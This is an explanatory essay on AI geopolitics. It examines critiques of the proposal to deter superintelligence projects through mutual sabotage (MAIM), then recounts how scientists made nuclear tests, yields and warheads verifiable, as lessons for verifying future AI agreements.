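A state with a large lead in AI would still have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a leak-proof missile defense possible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome. Delaney notes that a country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that a disarming attack might still leave dozens of warheads. By McGeorge Bundy's standard, dozens would be more than enough to deter an attack. People who know how submarines hide and how warheads fail are better placed than AI researchers to judge whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, though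 they would have to guess what a superintelligence could invent.

Others question whether the lead would come suddenly. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), expects progress to come in many small steps, uneven across fields, with years between a discovery and a working product. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington security research institute CNAS, considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. It argues that a country that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military strength, which might not always work.

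But sabotage depends on what leaders believe, and they may believe a sudden, decisive lead is possible even if it isn't. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that push states toward attacking early. Drawing on the paper, the newsletter Import AI raised a problem for anyone advising a government. Officials must understand powerful AI to prepare for it, but those convinced that it will transform the balance of power may be readier to attack a rival's project.

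### Seeing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies too much on chips, computing power and data centers as signs of progress. New algorithms and designs and better ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and they are harder to see from outside. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had developed for much less than American companies spent on their best models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

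Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was trying to build superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. American intelligence underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and later overestimated its missile force, creating fears of a "missile gap". Those fears contributed to an arms buildup, but under MAIM a similar overestimate could lead to an attack.

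Better spying would help only up to a point. Abecassis notes that AI developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model can gain abilities after its main training ends. Even if a foreign agency read all of a laboratory's email, it could not learn about abilities that the laboratory's staff did not know about. Arnold adds that several laboratories may be working at many sites, and that the spying needed to follow a rival's progress is hard to tell from spying to steal its methods.

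Governments would also have to decide what counts as going too far. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects that this research would take months to produce a superintelligence and would be visible enough to disrupt. Abecassis thinks it might take much less time, and that waiting until this point to act leaves almost no margin for error. A country could also approach the line in steps too small to justify a response. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI coding agents are already crucial to building AI. Outsiders might not notice when the last human researcher leaves the process.

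In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 essay with Delaney, Wildeford argues that the line is less clear for AI than in nuclear deterrence, where it is a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, though no one has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney adds that NATO has no precise rule for when it would shoot down an intruding Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably be bolder if it expected no response. In both cases, however, the victim would know that something had happened, whereas with an AI project the rival might not know until it was too late to respond.

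Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government can't make the threat until it has a limit it can monitor, and it can't monitor the limit without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with espionage and deliberately ambiguous limits, and make both more precise as the two sides talked. This might avoid the circularity, but the riskiest period would come at the start, when each side knew least.

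### Stopping a project without starting a war

The best argument for the third premise is that the leading AI projects are currently easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few weak points. Protecting all this would take time and money that a company needs to keep up with its competitors.

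Damaging a project is easier than ending it. Abecassis points out that developers can resume from an earlier version of a model. He cites Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program, which probably affected only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Mazarr, recalling the RAND critique, says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Sabotage that delayed a project by three months would succeed only if the attacker could use that time to catch up or negotiate.

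Whether a government believes the threat depends on politics as well as capability. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following them up, so Washington might take a real one for a bluff. Bombing another country's civilian data centers would also break current norms and risk retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp the stakes, and think increasingly serious responses would show resolve. Proving technical capability is harder, because a government that reveals how its sabotage works helps the target defend itself.

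The RAND critics considered escalation the worst problem. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how a false alarm could escalate, because a government that thinks its rival is about to attack its data centers has a reason to attack first, and the rival knows this. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but blame the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack even if no one had written about MAIM. They argue that their proposals would at least give governments smaller steps to take before a missile strike and more chances to talk.

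That argument is stronger if a rival could gain a decisive lead within months. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, a policy of publicly threatening sabotage would add a danger that might not otherwise arise.

MAIM also works only while projects remain vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that if laboratories became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be "dangerously unstable". Delaney therefore lists keeping cybersecurity below the highest level as one policy that a supporter of MAIM might favor. Weak security could also help other countries or criminals steal a model's weights, though *Superintelligence Strategy* includes a non-proliferation policy.

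### What models and wargames have found

Delaney gives rough odds for the forecast in the case where the United States leads and China responds. He puts the chance at 70 percent that China would expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months and, if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgments, and he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to retaliate forcefully.

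*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root 2026), uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China. It starts with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly although both would be better off cooperating. In this version, the two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each sabotages the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a preemptive strike makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

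*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, V the value of succeeding and D the damage from retaliation. Ignoring the fixed cost of acting, the strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than (1 − π)D/π. With a 10 percent chance of success, V would have to be more than nine times D. This is the same condition as for MAIM, with 1 − π in place of q.

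In the paper's model of the AI race, a country that waits does not reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the severity of the disaster (D) does not affect its decision. This result assumes that no one can retaliate against or stop a country that races ahead, and MAIM is an attempt to create that threat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a model in which two states each choose to race or pause, and winning can do a state more harm than good. Above certain thresholds of harm, pausing is in the states' own interest. The models disagree largely because they assume different payoffs, which no one has measured.

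In the wargame Intelligence Rising, players typically form four teams representing governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI. This supports the MAIM forecast that states would act to stop a rival from pulling ahead, but it also means that the prospect of an attack had not deterred the leader. In the exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed both without stopping either. He acknowledges that the sample was small.

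RAND ran an exercise, described in its report *Infinite Potential* (2025), in which players advising the US government faced a Chinese AI "moonshot" program and then an American company that said it had reached AGI. The players found that they first had to judge whether the technical claims were true, and they wanted the government to build its own capacity to understand frontier AI at home and abroad. In August 2026, CNAS was still urging Washington to work through a scenario about when and how to block a Chinese AGI project.

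### Deterring a weapon's development

Nuclear deterrence mostly aims to prevent a weapon's use, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) aims to prevent development. The use of a nuclear weapon is sudden and unmistakable, and a country with forces that can survive an attack can wait to respond until it is sure. AI development is gradual, takes place largely inside companies, and also produces useful products. A country threatening to stop it has to act before anyone has been harmed, and the longer it waits for better evidence, the less its action may achieve.

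Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two kinds of deterrence differ, but think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They argue that MAIM does not require a government to absorb an attack first, or even to admit to the sabotage. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force.

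Preventive attacks on nuclear programs have a mixed record. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq then worked on enriching uranium in secret, and inspectors learned the scale of the effort only after the 1991 Gulf War. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to build one. In June 2025 the United States bombed enrichment sites in Iran. In both cases the attackers had only a few important buildings to hit, and the target had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

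A threat between the United States and China would have neither advantage. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before its first test, and decided against it. The United States also did not attack the Soviet program during the four years when it was the only country with the bomb. There is no known case of an attack stopping the weapons program of a rival that already had nuclear weapons.

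Two RAND proposals from 2026 would rely on protection instead. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also disperse and defend its own projects and make its society more resistant to AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose deterring conflict through resilience, drawing on what stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Both proposals would require a government to learn a great deal about its own laboratories' weaknesses. That should be easier than discovering a rival's progress, though Mazarr wants good intelligence on China as well. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that secretive, heavily protected projects would make rivals panic.

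## How scientists made nuclear tests detectable

The United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other's nuclear programs, and from the late 1950s they tried to negotiate limits. They first sought a ban on nuclear tests, which would have made new weapons much harder to develop. The American government would not give up testing permanently unless it could tell whether the Soviet Union had stopped too.

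Verification means checking by measurement or inspection whether a party keeps an agreement. For nuclear tests, experts have to detect a signal, locate its origin, and then determine whether it came from a bomb or something else, such as an earthquake. If a treaty limits the size of tests instead of banning them, they also have to measure the explosion's yield. A country can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, and much of the argument over test bans came from confusing them.

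### Debris from the first Soviet test

The United States learned to detect foreign tests before it had any agreement to verify. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, made the air forces responsible for spotting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. Three months later a panel under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, had "grave doubts" about detecting them from far away, according to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*. American tests in the Pacific in 1948 showed that aircraft fitted with paper filters could collect bomb debris from the air. Weather planes then began flying regular routes downwind of the Soviet Union.

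On 3 September 1949 a plane carrying air filters flew from Japan to Alaska. Doyle Northrup, the technical director of the Air Force detection unit, and Rock describe the results in an account for the CIA's classified journal. A filter exposed for three hours gave 85 radioactive counts per minute. The alert threshold was 50, lowered from 100 a month earlier. A second filter from the same flight gave 153. This was the system's 112th alert, and all the earlier ones had had natural causes, such as earthquakes. But as technicians kept measuring how fast the radioactivity faded, the material on the filters looked more and more like fresh fission products.

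Over the next two weeks, 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Chemists at Tracerlab, a private contractor, and at Los Alamos analyzed the debris. Each fission product decays at its own rate, so the ratio between short-lived and longer-lived ones shows how old the debris is. Meteorologists traced the air's path backward to find where it had been when the debris formed. The debris also revealed part of the bomb's design, a plutonium core inside a layer of uranium.

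Vannevar Bush, who had run American scientific research during the war, chaired a panel to review the evidence, with Oppenheimer as a member. The panel concluded that the debris was consistent with an atomic bomb exploded over Asia in late August. President Truman accepted the finding, and on 23 September he announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. Plutonium from rainwater collected in Alaska later helped rule out a reactor accident. But in January 1953, a few days after leaving office, Truman told a reporter he was not convinced that the Russians had a working bomb.

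The filters had detected and identified the explosion but could not show its size. Analysts rechecked recordings of very low-pitched sound and found weak signals they had missed at two stations. From these they worked out the test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and a yield of about 20 kilotons.

The detection system had nearly lost much of its funding. The Air Force unit had asked for $30 million for one year's research, and a Defense Department board cut this to $12 million and then $6 million. The board's advisory committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, thought that listening for distant explosions showed little promise. By mid-September 1949, while the laboratories were analyzing the debris, the board had ordered a further cut, but the unit persuaded the board's chairman to reverse it.

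### The forecast that debris overturned

American intelligence analysts had been forecasting the date of the first Soviet bomb for three years. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, Steury (2005) shows that their forecasts became more precise but less accurate. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and they repeated that estimate five days before the test. Burr (2009) notes that a CIA office repeated it again on 20 September, when the Air Force already had samples of radioactive debris from the test.

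Much of the error came from a wrong estimate of how much uranium ore the Soviet Union had. Analysts relied on prewar geological surveys and did not know about the deposits the Soviets were mining in the Urals. A warning came in January 1947, when a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can separate uranium metal from its ore, and this much could have produced up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a program that large.

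Most of the scholars in *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues) blame the failure on the government, which shut outside scientists out of intelligence work after the war. That can't be the whole explanation, because, as Steury points out, the analysts were themselves nuclear physicists and engineers, many from the Manhattan Project. He suggests that people used to hard data may have struggled to trust spies' reports over a geological survey.

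### The Geneva experts

Debris is good evidence of a test because nature does not produce it. But in September 1957 the United States set off a 1.7-kiloton bomb, code-named Rainier, so deep under the Nevada desert that none of its radioactive products escaped. Distant instruments could detect only its tremor, which could be mistaken for an earthquake.

By then fallout from open-air tests had alarmed people around the world, and both superpowers were discussing a ban. Eisenhower, now president, insisted that scientists first work out how to monitor one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that this was a political question but gave in. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. Its mandate was to study how to detect violations of a possible agreement to suspend tests.

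The two sides understood this mandate differently, according to the most detailed technical history, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). The Americans thought the experts would find out whether a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT) was feasible. The Soviets thought the meeting was a formality before a ban. They sent a senior diplomat along with their scientists, while the State Department sent three junior observers.

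The experts soon agreed that they could detect tests in the air and the oceans. For underground tests, they had data from a single nuclear explosion, Rainier, and one accepted way to tell a bomb from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. The method works only if the first movement stands out from the background trembling. It also depends on honest operators, since anyone running a station could reverse the recording by switching a few wires.

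The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced to pick up the sound of explosions in the air, and wanted to leave underground tests to existing earthquake stations. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to 1 kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected it to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. The conference adopted a system based on his plan.

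The experts estimated that even with this network, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like 5-kiloton explosions. Someone would have to visit the site of each one to be sure. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The scientists left that dispute to the diplomats.

### New data and the big hole

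In October 1958, just before the diplomats met, the United States carried out another series of tests, Hardtack II, which included several underground explosions. Their signals were weaker than the Rainier data had suggested. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviets that the Geneva network would meet its 90 percent standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, instead of 5. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts, told officials that the new data were much more reliable than Rainier's but that more tests could change the estimates again.

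The second setback was a theory that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In the middle of a large enough cavity, the pressure drops so much before it reaches the walls that the rock springs back, and far less energy goes into the waves. Albert Latter and colleagues at RAND, working on a suggestion by the weapons physicist Edward Teller, calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton explosion might look like one of 1 kiloton. The State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* said that this "large hole" had introduced "a new kind of uncertainty" and that the experts' control system needed to be reexamined.

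Soviet and American scientists met again in late 1959 to discuss the new evidence, and they disagreed about nearly all of it. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth went through the transcripts and found that the scientists split entirely along national lines. The Soviets said the American seismometers differed from the type agreed in 1958. They also wanted to exclude readings from stations between about 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from the explosion, where the structure of the Earth's interior weakens the waves. The Americans insisted on using all the data. For the largest explosion, the Soviets calculated an average magnitude of 5.1 and the Americans 4.8.

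The two delegations then fitted different lines to the relation between the magnitude M of the tremor and the yield Y in kilotons. With logarithms to base 10, they were:

- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The American and Soviet lines differ by only about 0.1 in magnitude for a 20-kiloton explosion, but for 1 kiloton the American line gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so an explosion of lower magnitude could be confused with many more earthquakes. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion, and the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000.

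Barth found no instruction telling the Americans to stress disagreement, and no sign that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments. The data were thin enough to support either side's reading, and each delegation knew which one its government would find useful. Politics did not explain everything, since Latter, who opposed a test ban, presented the muffling theory together with Hans Bethe, one of the ban's best-known supporters. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets finally accepted the theory in principle but doubted that anyone could put it into practice.

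The results of later experiments fell between the two positions. In 1959 an American review panel had expected a tenfold reduction in apparent yield. In 1966 the United States set off a small nuclear device inside a cavity in a Mississippi salt dome, and the cavity made the signal about 70 times weaker. An earlier and much larger nuclear explosion had created that cavity, and a country trying to test in secret could hardly make one the same way. Secretly digging a big enough hole and disposing of the rock or salt would be a large project.

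### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

For the next four years the negotiators argued mostly about inspections. By 1961 the United States was asking for 20 a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 the Americans lowered their demand to between eight and ten. Khrushchev, who considered inspectors a cover for espionage, offered two or three.

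Seismology was improving meanwhile, partly because the dispute had brought it a great deal of money. American scientists found that seismometers in deep boreholes picked up signals five to ten times more clearly. They also found that their earlier estimate of the number of moderate Soviet earthquakes had been more than double the true figure. Other results were discouraging. In December 1961 the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device in salt in New Mexico, and its signal was stronger than that of a 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada. The bomb was about 350 meters down, but seismologists calculated a depth of 130 kilometers. Under rules the Soviets had proposed, that depth would have classified the explosion as an earthquake and ruled out an inspection.

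Congressional hearings on verification in March 1963 showed that a comprehensive ban would probably not get the two-thirds majority it needed in the Senate. In July Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Kennedy's envoy tried once more in Moscow for a full ban. The only seismologist in his delegation asked to meet Soviet colleagues but learned that they were all away or unavailable. The Limited Test Ban Treaty that followed has no inspections or control posts, because each country could watch for the banned tests with its own equipment.

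Over the next 30 years, countries carried out more than 1,500 nuclear tests underground. Richards and Zavales conclude that the American experts had been far too pessimistic. In 1959 Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, had told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the real number was about zero. Romney had assumed that 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occurred worldwide each year, but the modern figure is about 7,500. He had also expected a dense network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 to 4.5, but even a sparser network can detect them down to 3 to 3.5.

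The biggest improvement was a better way to tell explosions from earthquakes. The 1958 experts had considered only the fastest waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. Earthquakes also send strong, slow waves along the surface, because a fault takes time to slip and does so over a wide area. An explosion is compact and sudden, so its surface waves are much weaker. In 1963 seismologists compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Among events with interior waves of the same size, most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion. By the late 1960s this method was good enough to monitor a ban on tests above magnitude 4.75, a threshold the United States had proposed in 1960.

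Better estimates might not have produced a full ban in 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported even the limited treaty only if extensive underground testing continued, and Khrushchev had for years refused to allow more than a few inspections. But the American side cited the pessimistic estimates as its reason for needing so many inspections. Richards and Zavales also point out that governments kept asking scientists whether the monitoring was good enough, a question better instruments could not settle because the answer depended on how much cheating a country was willing to risk.

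### Reading yield from a tremor

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. By then scientists could easily detect and identify an explosion that large, but measuring its yield was hard.

Seismologists calculate magnitude from the size of the waves at many stations. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means waves ten times larger. To find the yield, they use the formula m = a + b log Y, where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. Solving for Y gives Y = 10^((m − a)/b). They determine a and b from explosions of known yield, and the values are different for each test site.

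Richards and Zavales give one formula for Nevada, published in 1981, and one for the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, published in 1992:

| | Nevada | Soviet site |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y |
| Magnitude of a 150-kiloton test | 5.68 | 6.08 |
| Yield at magnitude 6.1 | about 490 kilotons | about 160 kilotons |

Suppose a Soviet test registers magnitude 6.1. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, a yield of about 490 kilotons, which is more than three times the 150-kiloton limit. The formula for the Soviet site gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, a yield of about 160 kilotons. The Nevada formula would give about 470 kilotons even for a Soviet test exactly at the limit.

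The difference comes from geology. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs part of the seismic waves, while the Soviet site lies on old, cold rock that carries them well. The type of rock immediately around the bomb matters too. American seismologists knew the yields of their own tests but had to guess how large a correction to apply to the Soviet ones.

Even with the right formula, a reading of 160 kilotons would not prove a violation. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36 percent, so the true yield could be from 117 to 215 kilotons. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

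In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, though it called the evidence ambiguous. Many academic seismologists, among them Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, replied that the government was correcting too little for geology and that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The treaty provided a way to settle the matter by requiring each country to give the other geological data on its test sites and the yields of some past explosions. But the exchange would begin only after ratification, and the United States had not ratified the treaty, partly because of doubts about verification.

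### Private stations and a joint experiment

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. By July American university scientists were recording in Kazakhstan, which no Western government had managed to arrange. The Soviet Union had paused its tests, and when it resumed them in 1987 it made the Americans switch off their instruments during each explosion, so they could not measure Soviet yields directly. They could still study earthquakes and other distant signals, from which they learned how well the local rock carried seismic waves and how little background noise there was. The project also showed that the Soviet government would now accept foreign instruments on its territory, which it had resisted for most of the previous three decades.

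The two governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. In August Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The American team lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb, so their method did not depend on distant seismic waves. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses sent down the cable showed how fast it was shortening. A more powerful explosion drives a faster shock wave, so the scientists could calculate the yield from its speed.

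Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so scientists could use the independent figure for the yield Y and the measured magnitude m to check the formula for that site instead of relying on one from Nevada. But the cable method required visitors to work next to another country's bomb for weeks, and it was less suited to small explosions. In June 1990 the two governments signed new rules that allowed on-site measurements of larger tests and seismic stations on each other's territory. The 150-kiloton treaty entered into force that December, more than 16 years after its signing.

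### The test-ban network

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, acting on a Swedish proposal, set up the Group of Scientific Experts, a small group of seismologists, to design an international exchange of seismic data in preparation for a full test ban. The group had more time than the 1958 conference, which had to produce an answer in one summer, and it kept working through years without serious test-ban negotiations. Its members ran large trials in 1984 and 1991 in which stations in many countries sent data to shared centers. A third trial began in 1995 and became the basis of the monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996.

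The network has 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously to a center in Vienna, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send data on request. A 1960 plan for the Geneva system happened to have the same total of 170. Richards and Zavales found that the 50 primary stations alone could detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, much better than the 1960 planners had expected from all 170 of theirs. By the formulas above, an unmuffled 1-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of 3.92 in Nevada and 4.45 at the old Soviet site.

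Other stations listen for sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Air sampling makes up for the main weakness of seismic data, which can show that an explosion took place but not that it was nuclear. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and more than 20 of the network's seismic stations detected it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of the ground after an underground nuclear explosion, and scientists traced it to the test.

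The treaty has not entered into force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The monitoring network operates anyway, but member countries cannot yet demand on-site inspections. Experts disagree about how well the network could identify very small or carefully muffled tests.

### Inspecting warheads without learning their design

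Detecting explosions does not show how many weapons a country already has. For decades arms control treaties avoided this problem by limiting missiles, bombers and submarines, which satellites can photograph. Inspectors first needed radiation measurements under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers.

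According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the SS-20, one of the banned Soviet missiles, looked identical from the outside to the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the Soviet Union could keep. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. The plutonium in warheads constantly gives off neutrons, which pass through the wall of a closed missile canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. Inspectors could hold a neutron detector at agreed points along the canister and compare the readings with those from a known missile. The readings showed which missile was inside but revealed little about how the warheads worked.

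A treaty that limited individual warheads, or required countries to dismantle them, would need more detailed measurements. Gamma rays from plutonium and uranium have energies that identify each isotope, so a good detector can confirm that a container holds weapons-grade material. But the same data could help an expert work out the shape and composition of the bomb. Neither the United States nor Russia would let the other's inspectors see the data, and showing it to inspectors from other countries could spread knowledge of weapon design.

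An information barrier is a device or procedure that lets inspectors get an answer without seeing the secret data behind it. In the simplest version, a detector and a small computer sit inside a sealed box. The computer compares the measurement with agreed limits and turns on a green or a red light. When the IAEA checks civilian material, its inspectors can see their own measurements. From 1996 to 2002, the IAEA, the United States and Russia worked on an information barrier for plutonium from weapons programs. It would check, for example, whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a set amount. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, see a similar need to keep models, data and code confidential when inspectors check AI projects.

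Both sides have to trust the box. The country being inspected fears that it might secretly store or transmit the data, and the inspectors fear that their hosts have rigged it to show green whatever it measures. Whoever handles the equipment last has a chance to tamper with it. One solution is to build many identical copies and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and pull apart. The box they take apart must never have been near a real warhead, because one that has could still hold secret data. Designers also keep the electronics as simple as possible, so that there are fewer places to hide something.

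A lump of plutonium could pass the same test as a warhead, so a green light does not prove that the container holds a warhead. Inspectors can compare each object with a warhead they know to be real, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do this without recording any secret data. Neutrons from an outside source pass through the warhead and leave a pattern of counts in a set of detectors behind it. That pattern would reveal the design, so before the measurement the host secretly loads each detector with the counts needed to reach a fixed total.

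Suppose each detector's total should be 1,000 counts, and a real warhead would add 300 to one detector and 700 to another. The host preloads the first with 700 and the second with 300. If the object is a real warhead, both detectors end up at about 1,000, and the inspector learns only that it matches. A fake would add different numbers, so some detectors would end up above or below 1,000.

The host might try to cheat by loading a set of detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the known warhead and which on the object under test. A host who cheats this way has a one-half chance of being caught in each round, so the chance of going undetected for five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.

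In 2016 researchers at Princeton tried the method on arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes and could tell when someone had changed the pattern. No arms control treaty has used this method or the sealed box to confirm that an object is a real warhead. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Its inspectors used neutron detectors only to check that objects their hosts had declared non-nuclear were not nuclear.

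## How scientists defined what non-proliferation had to control

Neutron detectors and sealed boxes can help inspectors check warheads that a country already has. Non-proliferation has to start much earlier, when a country may have only reactors, laboratories and trained physicists, all of which have peaceful uses. At that stage, governments need a controllable ingredient, something that every bomb-maker must have and that outsiders can track.

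A weapon ingredient can be controlled only if it is necessary, scarce, detectable and hard to replace. A country can skip an ingredient it doesn't need, and nobody can keep track of one that is everywhere. Inspectors can't verify a limit on an ingredient they can't detect, and builders will switch to a substitute if one exists. Most of what goes into a nuclear weapon fails at least one of these tests, since any industrial country has explosives, electronics and engineers. Scientists settled on fissile material, which has all four properties. People who propose limits on AI training compute hope that it does too.

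### A physics course for officials

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy, and the American government needed a proposal for it. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, appointed five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity and development agency, chaired the group. The others were a telephone executive, an engineer from General Electric, a chemist from Monsanto who had worked on the bomb, and J. Robert Oppenheimer.

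Most of the people working on the plan knew little or nothing about atomic energy. Oppenheimer taught them the physics and then largely drafted the report, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about AI and other new technologies. The consultants worked for more than seven weeks and visited the plants at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos. They had expected only to list options and their weaknesses, but they agreed on a plan.

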